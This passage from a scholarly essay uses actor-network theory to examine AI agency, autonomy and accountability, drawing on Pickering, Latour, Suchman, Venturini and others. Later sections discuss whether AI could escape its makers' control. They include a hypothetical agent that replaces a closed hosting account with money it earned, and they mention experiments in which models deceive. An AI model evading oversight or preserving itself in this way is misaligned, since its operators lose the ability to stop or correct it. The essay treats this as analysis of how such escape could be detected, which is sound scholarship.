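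Pickering kept the rest of the symmetry between humans and machines. Glaser changed his equipment, and his goals changed in response to it. Nothing determined in advance that he would end up with xenon and ethylene, and Pickering says only that some of these things "just happened". In *New Ontologies*, Pickering's vision becomes a "dance of agency" in which humans and nonhumans both keep taking on new forms.

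### Does an AI agent that writes plans cross the line?

A coding agent often begins a long job by writing a list of steps into a file. It ticks them off as it works and rewrites the list when a test fails. The list describes a state of the program that doesn't exist yet, and the agent tries to bring that state about. Pickering reserved this kind of goal-directed action for people, but the agent appears to do it too.

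His argument also leaves more room for machines with goals than it might seem to. He said only that we need goals to understand Glaser and don't need them to understand a bubble chamber, which doesn't rule out machines having goals in principle. Orseau and colleagues later turned roughly this comparison into a calculation, and a competent AI agent usually falls on Glaser's side of it for the length of a task. In a footnote he offered a further reason for breaking the symmetry: humans and instruments might write a text together, but only humans read it. An AI agent, however, reads its own to-do list, and anyone can check that this has an effect by deleting a step from the file and watching whether the agent skips it.

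This check is necessary because a written plan may have little to do with what the agent does next. Pickering's distinction depends on whether the goal explains the conduct, so a critic who objects that the agent doesn't understand its list needs a separate argument that understanding is also required.

A better objection is that the agent's goal comes from its user. The user asked for a working program, and each rewritten list still serves that request. Glaser's case looks different because he cared about something that stayed the same as his plans changed. He disliked the "factory environment" around the big accelerators and wanted to keep working in a small, quiet laboratory. That is why he had tried so hard to rescue cosmic-ray physics, and why he chose dense xenon, which allowed a smaller chamber, while Luis Alvarez at Berkeley built his hydrogen chamber with a budget of 2.5 million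 dollars. When Glaser eventually joined the Berkeley group, he was unhappy in the large team and left physics for molecular biology. This one preference explains his choices over about a decade and several projects. An ordinary coding agent has nothing comparable once the job ends, unless its scaffold saves notes for the next one.

Pickering's account of Glaser makes it hard to say that human goals come from within while machine goals come from outside. Glaser modelled his aims on existing equipment, and he couldn't have set out to build the bubble chamber without the example of the cloud chamber. Human and machine goals still differ in how long they last and how many setbacks they survive, but these are differences of degree.

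The same story bears on the claim about misaligned goals. Glaser turned to the xenon chamber because other routes had closed, not because anyone assigned it to him. If AI agents revise their aims as he did, an agent could end up working towards something its user never asked for, even if it had no secret aim at the start. This would fit the claim only if the agent kept the new aim once the obstacle that led to it was gone.

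In a blog post on Pickering's 1995 book, Spinuzzi (2004) discussed another proposed difference, that humans delegate tasks to nonhumans but never the reverse. Spinuzzi disagreed, and thought the tuning of instruments was a counterexample. AI agents provide clearer counterexamples. An agent that reaches a login page and asks its user to type the password has delegated a task to a human, although that task is part of a job the human delegated to it.

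Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for many years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, would not have distinguished people from machines by their plans. In the 1980s she filmed people making copies with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for the job and treated whatever it sensed, such as a button press, as the next step. It could not hear users telling each other that they were lost, so it sometimes went on instructing people who had misunderstood the previous step. Suchman concluded that plans don't control what people do. A canoeist may plan a route down the rapids, but once in the water she has to respond to the current, and the plan mainly helps her get into a good position to do so. The copier's help system had a plan but very little of this ability to respond. Current AI agents do much better because they can read an error message or a complaint and adjust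 what they do, though they can still respond only to what reaches them as input.

### What happens to responsibility when a thing gets credit for acting?

The sociologist Monica Casper raised a different objection to symmetry, drawing on her study of fetal surgery. *Reframing and grounding nonhuman agency* (Casper, 1994) asks what makes a fetus an agent. Timaite and Castelle report in *Agents without Agency* that Casper saw crediting nonhumans with agency as a political act as well as an analytical one, because it can deflect attention from the accountability and power of the people involved. ANT also largely takes the categories "human" and "nonhuman" for granted, but people often dispute which one applies to a fetus.

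The surgery Casper studied shows why she thought vocabulary was dangerous. *The making of the unborn patient* (Casper, 1995) describes operations in which surgeons open a pregnant woman's abdomen and uterus, lift the fetus partly out, repair it and put it back. The woman then faces weeks of intensive monitoring and, if all goes well, a caesarean. Once the medical staff speak of the fetus as the patient, it becomes easier to treat the woman as its surroundings. One heading in the dissertation quotes the phrase "optimizing mom to save her fetus". Casper argues that every investment in the fetus has consequences for the woman carrying it, and she wanted doctors to see the surgery as a women's health issue. To counter political claims about fetal humanity, she wrote of a fetus "which" instead of "who", except when quoting others.

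Latour and Callon replied to their critics that symmetry is only a rule for the analyst's words, which was meant to leave the facts open. Casper's hospital example directly challenges that reply. The choice of words there was already part of the dispute, so an analyst who called woman and fetus actors in the same sense would have taken one side without noticing.

Latour could have replied that ANT accounts add participants and need not remove any. His own account of the speed bump led back to the engineers and the chancellor, and a thorough account of fetal surgery would include the woman, her insurer and the surgeons' ambitions. This is true of ANT done well, but Casper worries about how people use the vocabulary when they have an interest in the result, and a rule of method can't prevent that.

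Treating a fetus as an agent puts new demands on the pregnant woman, but a company tends to bear less responsibility when its chatbot is treated as one. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger who had relied on wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found this remarkable, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

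Autonomous weapons raise the same problem with more at stake. In 2016, Suchman and the technology researcher Jutta Weber rejected the idea that autonomy is a built-in capacity of a machine, so they saw no point in asking how much of it a weapon has. They described agency and autonomy as effects of practices that "either conjoin humans and machines or delineate differences between them" (quoted in Timaite and Castelle). Yet they also insisted on spelling out the differences between humans and machines. Treating agency as spread over a whole arrangement is consistent with singling out the humans in it if the differences concern what each part can answer for. Suppose a weapon attacks any vehicle with a certain radar signature. Someone chose the signature, someone set the area and the hours, and someone judged that the risk to bystanders was acceptable. The word "autonomous" draws attention to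 the moment when the weapon fires, after all those people have made their decisions. Better sensors would make the weapon more accurate, but people would still have made those decisions.

### Who decides where the machine ends?

Suchman returned to her copier study in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), a much enlarged edition of her earlier book. By then she had read ANT with sympathy. She accepted that people and machines shape one another, and that the boundary between them depends on how people arrange and describe them. But she argued that they don't shape each other in the same way. The copier taught office workers where to put the paper and what to press, but people at Xerox decided what it could sense and what it would treat as a mistake. When users got stuck, only people could look at the films and redesign the machine. Granting that the copier acted did not reduce the responsibility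 of the people at Xerox for how they had set it up.

In a 2023 commentary, Lucy Suchman pointed out that even fierce arguments about AI tend to take for granted that AI is a single thing. Critics who warn of what "AI" will do may help its sellers by agreeing that it is one thing with a will of its own. She advises asking what someone has built, for whom and from what. This advice is sound, but it doesn't answer someone who already knows what a particular agent consists of and wants to know whether it will look for a way round a blocked command. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star raised a related question about the people whom a network leaves out.

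The sociologist Trevor Pinch gives a smaller example of how people settle such boundaries in *On making infrastructure visible* (2010). A rabbi asked the town of Ithaca, New York, for permission to mark out an eruv, a symbolic enclosure inside which Orthodox Jews may carry things on the Sabbath. The utility companies' poles and wires would serve as the wall, with some plastic columns added to line everything up. The town's lawyer wondered whether this made the poles into signs, which the town regulates. The rabbi said it couldn't, since most people would never notice, but the lawyer answered that anything that conveys information to some people might count as a sign. The poles would change what one group of residents did on Saturdays without affecting the others, and a planning committee had to decide the matter. Pinch thinks ANT's symmetry distracts researchers from such disputes over what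 a thing means and whether it should count, and he wants intention and meaning back at the centre.

The company behind a chatbot usually decides in advance whether the chatbot has a first name, says "I" and claims to be sorry. These choices affect how readily users treat it as a person, and most users have no say in them.

### Which of these differences could better AI remove?

Intention is the difference between humans and machines most likely to shrink as AI improves. Pickering drew this distinction from studying quarks, microbes and machine tools, so evidence about another kind of machine can change it, and agents that write and revise plans have already weakened it within single tasks. To remove it, they would have to hold on to an aim for years, as Glaser did, through the collapse of several projects and after anyone who might have suggested the aim had lost interest. The maze and tower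 experiments covered only short tasks with the goal in the prompt, so they are far from showing that AI systems can do this, but they don't show that it is impossible either.

Skill alone does not make an AI system accountable. A legislature could make a mediocre system liable for its own debts, as legislatures have long done for companies, or refuse to do so for a brilliant one. An AI agent with its own money could pay compensation, but someone would have to decide that this counts as answering for the harm and that the people who built the agent need not answer for it. Better AI does affect accountability indirectly, because the less anyone can foresee what an agent will do, the harder it is to show that a particular engineer or officer was careless. As a result, neither a human nor the machine may end up being held responsible, which is worse than blaming either one.

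The question of where to draw the boundary falls somewhere between these two. AI systems can already draft definitions and argue about them with the public, so they can influence where people draw the line, which is enough to make them actors in the dispute in ANT's sense. People still decide what to train, what to call it and when to switch it off. They have that advantage only as long as they control those decisions, and they have never shared it equally. If a company designs a chatbot to be more convincing, the company might gain power from this well before the chatbot does.

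Pickering breaks the symmetry between humans and machines only over intention, while Casper and Suchman care more about accountability and the boundary between humans and machines, which they treat together. Popular arguments about AI often hold its makers responsible on the grounds that the machine doesn't really want anything. The conclusion is right, but anyone who came to believe that a newer AI agent had goals could infer from this argument that its makers were not responsible. Employees have intentions, and their employers are still responsible for much of what they do at work.

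## Can an AI system be autonomous if it is a network?

An employee relies on her employer's computers, premises and money, yet she may work for weeks without anyone telling her what to do next. An AI agent also relies on a company's computers and money, and it can work for hours between instructions. Some writers who use actor-network theory think the AI agent cannot be acting on its own, because it needs so many people and machines. Their argument begins with how a network comes to look like a single thing.

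### How many parts does a projector have?

Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, points out that most people see a television as one object with few visible parts, but when it breaks it quickly becomes a network of components and repairs, especially for the person repairing it. He also cites BCCI, an international bank that regulators closed in 1991. Small businesses treated it as a safe place to keep their money until it turned into a network of criminal transactions. Law's third example is the human body, whose workings healthy people barely notice until they fall ill.

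This is punctualization, the treatment of a whole network as one thing or one actor. Law explains that people do this because everything depends on endless other things, and nobody can attend to them all. When a network works as one block, people stop seeing it and see only "the action itself and the seemingly simple author of that action". This simplification lets a shopkeeper, for example, pay a supplier through a bank without knowing how banks settle their accounts. But it lasts only while the parts work together, and Law expects them to resist, break down or "make off on their own".

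In ANT, a black box is a network whose parts no longer need attention. Callon and Latour (1981) used this idea in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* to explain why some actors are so much bigger than others. Sociologists usually assumed that a state or a large company belonged to a different level from a person, but Callon and Latour treated scale as something actors build for themselves. In their account, an actor grows by relying on relations that it no longer has to think about. A general's order to advance is only a few words, which anyone could say, but it moves an army because training, maps, pay and supply lines have become reliable enough for him to ignore. If the soldiers desert, his orders have no effect.

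In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope*, Latour uses an overhead projector as an example of a black box. While a lecture goes well, nobody thinks about the projector. When it fails, repairers gather to adjust a lens or tighten a bulb, and the audience remembers that the machine has parts, each with its own job. The projector has quickly gone from having no parts to being one thing and then many. Soon the audience is watching a group of people follow a routine around a machine. Each part is itself a black box with more parts inside, and Latour asks readers to look around the room and consider how many people would turn up if each thing in it broke.

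Latour describes seven stages by which a set of unconnected things becomes a single object that nobody notices, and a crisis can send any assembly back through them. So the number of actors in a projector isn't fixed, but depends on what has gone wrong.

### What the name of a chatbot covers

People who say "the model did it" are punctualizing. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that she can cancel a loan within thirty days, when the limit is fourteen. The chatbot's name covers the model's weights and the text a developer trained them on, which millions of people wrote for other purposes. It also covers the people contractors paid to grade practice answers, the instructions that the bank's staff wrote and customers never see, a scaffold that searches the bank's documents, a filter that blocks some replies, and a setting for how randomly the model chooses words. All of this runs in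 a data centre, under a contract that may let the developer replace the model with a newer one. The customer's own wording also affected the answer.

In *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, Tommaso Venturini (2023), who had worked with Latour, adds to the list the mass of material that people had put online, the reuse of graphics processors for this kind of calculation, the transformer (the mathematical design behind most language models), and the low interest rates that let companies pay for experiments. Puzio (2025), in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, adds the environment, the devices on which people use the model, and the model's effects on their bodies.

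Puzio and Venturini both want to reveal a hidden network. Puzio treats it as a reason to recognise several kinds of agency, including nonhuman ones, while Venturini treats it as a reason to stop worrying that machines will escape the people who make them. Listing the network's parts is not enough to determine which writer is right.

Opening the black box can also show that the model caused the error. If the bank's search tool fetched an old page with the thirty-day limit, the model repeated what was on the page and the fault lay in the bank's documents. But the page may be correct and the instructions clear, and the chatbot may still give the wrong limit whenever someone asks in a worried tone. Engineers can then swap one part at a time, and if the error disappears only when they change the model, "the model did it" is a fair summary.

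### The gun and the person holding it

Latour thought that the parts of a network change each other, unlike bricks, which stay the same whatever wall they are in. His example in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* is the American argument over guns. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) answers that people kill people. Latour admits that he caricatures both sides. In the campaigners' version, a decent citizen becomes a criminal because she is holding a gun. In the NRA's version, the gun adds only speed, since a person is already good or bad before she picks it up.

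Latour describes the event as a detour. Someone is angry and wants revenge, but she isn't strong enough, so she reaches for a gun. She may then carry out her original plan, using the gun only as a tool, or the gun's "script" may take over. He thinks the most common result is a goal that neither had before. She wanted to injure someone, but with the gun in her hand she wants to kill. The gun has also changed from an object in a drawer to a weapon pointed at somebody. Latour calls the combination a citizen-gun and writes that "it is neither people nor guns that kill".

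He compares the popular belief that technology is a neutral tool under complete human control with the popular belief that it has a destiny of its own, which no human can master. He regards them as mirror images, since in both the person and the machine are already fully formed and the question is which one controls the other.

Both beliefs are common in arguments about AI, and the gun example suggests that each misses something. Suppose a manager gives an AI agent access to her mailbox so that it can answer twenty complaints. It works so fast that by the evening she has decided to write to everyone who has ever complained. Neither she nor the agent had this goal in the morning, so people and software working together can produce a goal that nobody planned. The new goal still depends on the manager, though, so the example doesn't show that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them. If she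 dropped the idea, we have no reason to think the agent would carry on with it.

### The case against AI autonomy

Latour discussed AI with the American novelist Richard Powers in *A dialog with Richard Powers in Honor of HAL* (Latour and Powers, 1997), which they wrote electronically over several months. HAL is the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Much of the dialog concerned the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. If the judge can't reliably tell which is which, Turing thought, we have about as much reason to call the machine intelligent as to call a person intelligent.

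Powers found this unsettling and wondered whether, if a mindless machine can pass, he himself passes honestly or only by cheating. In the passages Venturini quotes, Latour objects to the test's setup. He thought comparing a "naked, isolated intelligent human" with an equally isolated machine was as unrealistic as pretending that he and Powers were talking without any equipment between them. In his view, people and things are too entangled for anyone to separate them before the test begins, and he called intelligence the most heavily equipped human faculty.

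Latour also thought that equality was an odd thing to test for. In a Turing test for shovelling, anyone could tell the labourer from the earth-moving machine, because the machine shifts tons. We build machines because they do some things far better than we do, and together we are more powerful. He did not see why people took this inequality to mean that machines "are escaping us, and dominating us". Venturini found no other paper by Latour devoted to AI, but Latour discussed Turing's article again in *The Powers of Fac Similes* (2008), reading it alongside Powers's novels.

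Venturini builds on these remarks in an argument about generative AI. "Unsupervised" learning, he says, only means that nobody has labelled the examples, so the human work has moved elsewhere. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Latour told a French newspaper that one form of *Homo sapiens* had played another. Kasparov drew on centuries of chess tradition, and Deep Blue on recorded games and an enormous amount of work by IBM's programmers. Venturini finds the same reliance on human work in chatbots. After early models picked up racist abuse from the web, developers brought in people to judge the answers, so an attempt to make learning automatic ended up involving more people.

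He defines the "singularity" as the moment when AI breaks free of its human creators, and concludes that it is a myth because "nothing ever breaks free from anything". He thinks the myth also leads people to the wrong remedies. People who fear a rogue machine look for a technical way to unplug it, but if they saw an industrial conglomerate instead, they could turn to laws, economic incentives and public campaigns.

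Together with the projector and the gun, this raises a problem for calling an AI system autonomous. We have to say where the system ends before we can ask whether an action came from inside it. A punctualized name doesn't provide that boundary, because it can cover more or less of the network depending on the occasion. We can't find the boundary by removing parts either, because without a prompt and a scaffold the weights sit on a disk and do nothing, like the gun in the drawer.

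Moreover, whatever makes an agent look more independent also gives it more things to depend on. A chatbot without tools can only write. With a browser, an email account and a payment card it can book a journey, but it then depends on an airline, a mail provider and a bank. If AI improves by gaining connections, we should not expect better AI to be less dependent.

One of Venturini's supporting points is out of date. He wrote in 2023 that machines can improve by competing with each other only where success is easy to define, as in chess, and that a chatbot therefore needs a huge supply of human writing to imitate. Developers have since trained models partly on text from other models and on exercises that software can mark, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. This doesn't weaken his main argument, because the software that marks the exercises is one more thing the models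 depend on.

### People are networks too

Law applied the same reasoning to himself. Without his computer, colleagues, office, books and telephone, he wrote, he would be something quite different from a sociologist producing knowledge. He thought that thinking, writing, loving and earning all happen in networks that run through the body and beyond it, so that "an actor is also, always, a network". Latour makes the same point about the gun's owner. A gunner without a gun would still be human but no longer a soldier. Venturini agrees, describing how much infrastructure a city needs just to keep people alive, and how many schools, libraries, payrolls and cables it also needs for them to think.

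So if dependence on a network rules out autonomy, it does so for people as well. A follower of ANT can accept this, as Law does when he writes that no agent is ever "complete, autonomous, and final". But then dependence on a network gives us no more reason to doubt a report that an AI agent acted unsupervised than a report that a nurse did. When we call a nurse on the night shift autonomous, we mean that she decides for herself which patient to see first. She needs the hospital's drugs, charts and call bells to do this, but they don't reduce her autonomy, since without them she would have much less to decide.

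The argument about boundaries has the same weakness. A ward sister can usually find out whether a decision was the nurse's own, even though it is hard to say where the nurse ends and the hospital's procedures begin. She asks whether the procedure covered the case, and whether another nurse following it would have done the same. We can ask similar questions about an AI agent without first agreeing on a list of its parts.

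A defender of the argument could reply that a company chose the AI system's training, instructions and tools to make it do certain things, whereas nobody assembled the nurse for a purpose. This is a much better reason to doubt that AI systems act by themselves, but it concerns who directs the system and doesn't follow from ANT's point that everything is a network.

### Support, direction and the power to stop

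The autonomy claim is that an AI system can act without continuing human direction, however much support it needs. Before radio, the captain of a merchant ship depended on its owners, its builders, the crew and the wind, but for months at a time nobody could send him an order. A telephone salesman who must read from a script needs little more than a headset and a list of numbers, but someone else has chosen every word he says. An AI agent that reorganises a company's files overnight is like the captain in this respect, while a chatbot whose replies go out only after a member of staff approves them is more like the salesman, even if both run on the same model in the same data centre.

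AI researchers have mostly defined autonomy in terms of direction too. Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions from the 1990s, none of which requires an autonomous system to do without support. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings required a system to work without direct human intervention and have some control over its own actions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook, required it to succeed in many environments if it has time to adapt. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required it to pursue "its own agenda". Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the agent that reorganises files could count as autonomous even though its user set the goal. Under Franklin and Graesser's, that depends on whether a goal set by the user can be the agent's own. Needing a data centre would not disqualify the agent under any of the six definitions.

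Direction can also come from the past. Latour writes that the actions of people long gone still affect him through the objects they made, and an AI agent's training and standing instructions work in much the same way. They direct the agent only as far as they cover the situations it meets. The captain's written orders told him where to take the cargo, but probably not what to do if he found the harbour on fire. An agent that works for longer, in messier surroundings, will meet more situations that nobody foresaw, so human direction can weaken even though all the supports stay in place.

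Venturini's confidence that AI will not break free raises the question of whether anyone can stop it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It copied itself far more often than he had intended and slowed thousands of machines to a crawl. A friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the congestion kept most people from getting the message in time. The program had no aim of its own and depended entirely on computers that other people owned and ran, yet Morris could not stop it. The owners had to clear their machines themselves over the following days.

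Someone has power over a system through one of its supports only if they control that support, notice the problem in time and are willing to act, and only if the system can't get the same support elsewhere. Law similarly remarks that prison walls hold prisoners only as long as there are guards. A switch in a data centre also offers little protection if nobody is watching what the system does.

People and AI systems also depend on each other. If a hospital has arranged its wards around an AI scheduling system for two years, it can't suddenly switch the system off without putting patients at risk. Venturini describes the history of humans and technology as one of growing interdependence, and treats this as a reason to doubt that machines could escape. But the more people rely on a system, the harder it is for them to stop it, so interdependence can also weaken human control.

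Venturini's main worry is a network that no person directs. AI systems write posts, and people share the ones they expect recommendation algorithms to favour. The posts that spread are then more likely to end up in the training data of the next AI systems. He fears that this cycle will serve online advertising. Advertisers and platforms profit from it, but none of them decides what it produces, and most of the people who share the posts are just trying to reach an audience. Tracing an AI system back to its network may therefore show that no one is in charge. This is consistent with Latour's chapter, which rejects human mastery over machines as firmly as machines' mastery over humans.

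### What would count against Venturini's conclusion?

If "nothing ever breaks free from anything" means that everything needs something else, no observation could count against it, and it would be as true of moss as of AI. In Law's prison example, a prisoner who climbs over the wall still needs food, shoes and perhaps someone's help. She has still escaped, because the people who were holding her can no longer bring her back when they want to.

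If we held AI to the same standard, Venturini's conclusion would mean that the people who make and run an AI system will always be able to stop or redirect it. Some observations could count against that claim.

Some AI systems can already run independently of their makers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a copy on someone else's computer keeps working whatever the developer later decides. This independence is limited, because the computer's owner can still switch the copy off, and it exists because the developer chose to publish the weights.

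A more serious case would be a system that lost one of its supports and replaced it through its own actions. If a hosting company closed an agent's account, for example, the agent might open another elsewhere and pay for it with money it had earned. An observer would have to check that no person had arranged the replacement. She would also want to see the agent replace other lost supports, since a single success could come from a backup routine that an engineer had written and forgotten.

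Even this would not show that the agent had a goal of its own, because its user might have told it to stay online no matter what. Showing that it did would require a case where nobody's instructions explained why it kept going, and where it used its new account for something none of the people involved had asked for.

The system would still be a network in all of these cases. An ANT researcher could describe each one as a change of ties, in which one hosting company replaces another. Law remarks that the parts of a network may make off on their own, so someone can hold ANT's view of actors and still think that an AI system might get away from a particular company. Finding out whether any system has done so requires tests and investigations of incidents. ANT cannot be used to settle this in advance, because it counts everything as a network.

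Venturini could fairly reply that he was attacking the picture of a machine with no ties at all, and that companies' choices deserve most of the attention now. His political advice is sound as far as it goes, and following it can also help keep machines under control. A machine is most likely to get beyond anyone's reach at a company that keeps poor records and monitors its systems carelessly, and laws can make companies improve their records and monitoring. Venturini was also writing about systems that mostly produced text and images, for which replacing a lost server was hardly an issue.

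### Is agency something that observers grant?

Timaite and Castelle object to claims of AI autonomy for a different reason. They think it makes no sense to talk about a model's "increasing agency", as many AI researchers and companies do. They follow the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". On their view, agency is something people attribute to one another when they hold each other to account by praising, blaming, asking for reasons or expecting duties to be fulfilled. As evidence they cite a study by Fabian Anicker and a colleague in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle take this disagreement as a sign that agency depends partly on the observer and the situation. If agency were simply a property of the model, one group would have been mistaken.

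Timaite and Castelle also disagree with ANT here. Latour holds that a speed bump has agency because it makes a difference to drivers, but they would not call it an agent, because nobody asks it to justify itself. They think ANT's thin notion of agency fails to address power and accountability, and they prefer Anicker's idea of a social licence, which only some people are in a position to grant. They point out that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate.

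On this account, a network can be an agent. Companies are networks, and courts hold them to account. An AI system would likewise become an agent once people consistently held it to account, even if thousands of people had to maintain it. A machine that needed no help might never be held to account, and so might never become an agent. So although Timaite and Castelle share Venturini's dislike of talk about autonomous AI, they don't support his argument that dependence rules out autonomy.

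In 2025, they suggested questions that users could ask about their AI agents. Would you blame the agent for a failure and expect the blame to have any effect? Do its explanations have much to do with what it did? Would you give it a gift and expect something in return? They thought at least some of these questions sounded absurd, and took this to mean that there was plenty of talk about agents but little actual agency. Blame already has some effect on a system that saves notes between jobs, if it records the complaint and avoids the mistake next time, but the other two questions are still good ones.

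They also criticise experiments in which researchers give a model a goal, create a situation where deceit would help achieve it, and then report that the model deceived. They argue that these researchers treat the model from the start as an agent that must follow instructions and can guess how others will react, so it is unsurprising that they find an agent. This criticism of those experiments is reasonable, but it has much less force when a system conceals something although nobody gave it a goal that required concealment.

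Timaite and Castelle's claim that agency cannot increase fits poorly with the framework they use, which comes from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman and divides agency into accountability and flexibility. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, to design it to accomplish something, and to foresee how others will react. This capacity comes in degrees. We can measure how long an AI agent works before a person has to step in, or count the unexpected obstacles it gets past, and both numbers can rise whether or not anybody calls the result agency. The claim therefore holds for accountability, which depends on what people decide, but not for flexibility.

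Observers' beliefs can still affect an AI system's autonomy. A manager who becomes convinced that an AI agent can work by itself will probably stop reading its reports, and the agent will then work without her direction. Her belief helped bring this about, although the model didn't change. Researchers can observe this in offices and control rooms, as Emma Dahlin has done in her fieldwork with people who use machine learning in their jobs.

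## Where do studies of machine learning at work find agency?

Researchers can watch people decide how much a machine does by itself, whether in a hospital ward, a control room or the laboratory where people build it. Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist who had written a study of laboratory life with Latour, proposed in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985) that sociologists should take an interest in AI. He surveyed writing about AI and about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists to problems such as diagnosing an illness. Writers disagreed widely about what these programs could already do, and words such as "intelligence" and "expertise" were loose enough to suit any of their views. Woolgar thought AI gave sociologists an occasion to re-examine their central assumption, that there is something distinctively social about human behaviour.

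A sociologist could take up this proposal by studying machines as she would study people, or by studying the people who build and describe machines. The best-known fieldwork since then has mostly taken the second approach.

### The engineers who interviewed experts

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began observing American AI laboratories in 1986 and spent several years among people who built expert systems, many of them for medicine. Her essays were published after her death as *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001). The builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules for a program. They spoke of extracting knowledge, as if it lay ready in the expert's head, and complained that this step was slow. Forsythe thought they had misunderstood expert knowledge. Much of it is tacit, and people are often poor at describing what they do.

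The engineers had the same trouble with their own jobs. When Forsythe asked what their work was, they talked about writing programs and left out the meetings, the teaching and the help they gave colleagues, although she saw them spend much of their time on these. She argued that their systems left things out in the same way. For example, a program meant to explain migraine to patients mainly covered what doctors thought patients should know, and included little of what patients wanted to ask.

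Forsythe places agency with the builders, and especially with assumptions they shared but had never discussed. The migraine program affected patients in ways nobody in the laboratory had planned, which supports the claim that such programs have influence. But these unplanned effects came from a professional habit, so there is no need to suppose that the program had goals.

### How a label becomes behaviour

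Most AI programs now learn from examples instead of rules, so somebody has to produce the examples. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), Florian Jaton describes how researchers at a European technical institute produced them. He took part in the projects, seminars and social events of a computational photography laboratory from November 2013 to December 2015. For the first several months he followed two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, and recorded their weekly meetings in the cafeteria.

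The three wanted to write a program for saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a photograph that draw people's attention. It can help software crop or compress pictures. Such a program needs a "ground truth", a collection of photographs together with the answers that people have marked on them. Researchers use some of the collection to design the program and the rest to score it. The usual scores are

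precision = correct detections / everything the program detected,

recall = correct detections / everything it should have detected.

In Jaton's example, a program finds 30 targets, misses 18 and wrongly marks 12 other things. Its precision is 30/42, or 0.71, and its recall is 30/48, or about 0.62. Somebody has to decide what the targets are before either number can be calculated.

For saliency that decision was difficult, because people disagree about what catches the eye. In 2007 a team led by Tie Liu avoided this problem by asking only for the single most salient object. They gathered 130,099 photographs and kept 20,840 that seemed to contain just one. Three people then drew a rectangle around the object in each photograph, and the team kept only the photographs where the rectangles shared at least 80% of their pixels. This removed more than a third of them, leaving about 13,000. Other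 researchers competed on this definition of the problem for years afterwards. One of the students told Jaton that the pictures always had "a bird or something like this" in the centre.

The students and their colleague wanted a program that could handle cluttered photographs, take faces into account, and rank faces and objects against each other. No existing ground truth covered this, so they made one. They chose 800 photographs, mostly from Flickr, 632 of which contained people's faces. At a meeting in November 2013, one student suggested leaving out a picture of a basketball game because he recognised some of the players and would mark their faces for that reason alone. The postdoctoral researcher agreed that fame probably makes a face more important to viewers, and said they wanted to avoid modelling that.

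Thirty workers recruited through a crowdsourcing company then drew tens of thousands of rectangles on the photographs. The laboratory paid about 950 dollars for this work. The researchers would have preferred exact outlines, but expected that crowdworkers would draw them badly or charge too much. So they laid the rectangles over one another, discarded the regions that few workers had marked, and spent a week tracing outlines by hand. Each outlined face or object got the average score of its region. They then looked in 250 of the photographs for numerical features that went with high scores, and wrote these into the program.

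If the researchers kept to their decision about the basketball picture, the scores contained almost nothing about fame, and nobody had a reason to write a feature for it. The finished program would then rank a prime minister's face by the same features as a passer-by's, although most people would look at the prime minister first. Someone who used a camera with the program in it might call the program impartial, but this apparent trait would be the result of a short conversation in a cafeteria.

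The program beat all its rivals on the researchers' own photographs, and they submitted a paper to an important conference. The reviewers rejected it in June 2014 because the researchers had tested the program only on the ground truth they had made themselves. The researchers could easily have run it on the older collections, but programs designed for those collections would have beaten it. A year later they presented the same program and photographs at a smaller conference, this time with the ground truth as the main contribution, and won a prize.

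Jaton says the three were trying to make what Callon calls an obligatory passage point, something that others have to go through to get what they want. He places much of the agency in the ground truth, and his evidence is strong, because changing the ground truth changes which program wins. That is the sort of trial Latour asks for. But Jaton doesn't reduce the program to its data. In *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021), a book based on four years of study, he describes making ground truths, programming, and finding the mathematics that links the data as activities that form "an emergent and intertwined agency".

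### Engineers, metrics and code

A company that recommends songs can't ask strangers to mark the right one, so it needs another measure of success. The anthropologist Nick Seaver studied how engineers arrived at these measures. For *Computing Taste* (2022), he interviewed people who built music recommenders in the United States, mostly in the early 2010s, attended their conferences and spent time inside a company.

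Early researchers in the field tried to predict the ratings people would give, and scored a program by its root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. Companies later cared more about whether people kept listening. Seaver compares the resulting systems to traps, which a hunter can build well only by knowing the animal's habits. The engineers also had theories about listeners, including that most cared less about music than the engineers did.

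The same software can recommend different music depending on which of the two measures it is built to improve. Someone who gives difficult jazz five stars but plays soft pop all day at work will get more jazz from a program built to predict ratings, and more pop from one built to keep her listening. Seaver finds agency in the engineers, their metrics and their picture of the listener, and treats "the algorithm" as a name for an arrangement that people keep adjusting. Unlike Forsythe's, his study covers a case in which the builders know what they want from the user but the user may not.

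The sociologist Adrian Mackenzie, who also wrote a chapter for *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory*, edited by Blok, Farías and Roberts (2020), studied machine learning for *Machine Learners* (2017) by learning to do it himself. He worked through textbooks and scientific papers and wrote code instead of observing a laboratory. He noticed how much must be done to things in the world before a program can learn from them. A photograph of a cat and a sample of DNA must each become a row of numbers, which the program treats as a point in space. Learning then means finding a line or surface that separates some points from others.

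Mackenzie uses "machine learner" for people as well as programs. A person adjusts the program and uses its errors to decide what to try next, so Mackenzie places agency in the relation between them. This is close to ANT's symmetry, and it describes the daily work well. But a study of textbooks and code can't show who makes the final decision when a manager sets a deadline.

### What hospital staff say about their robot

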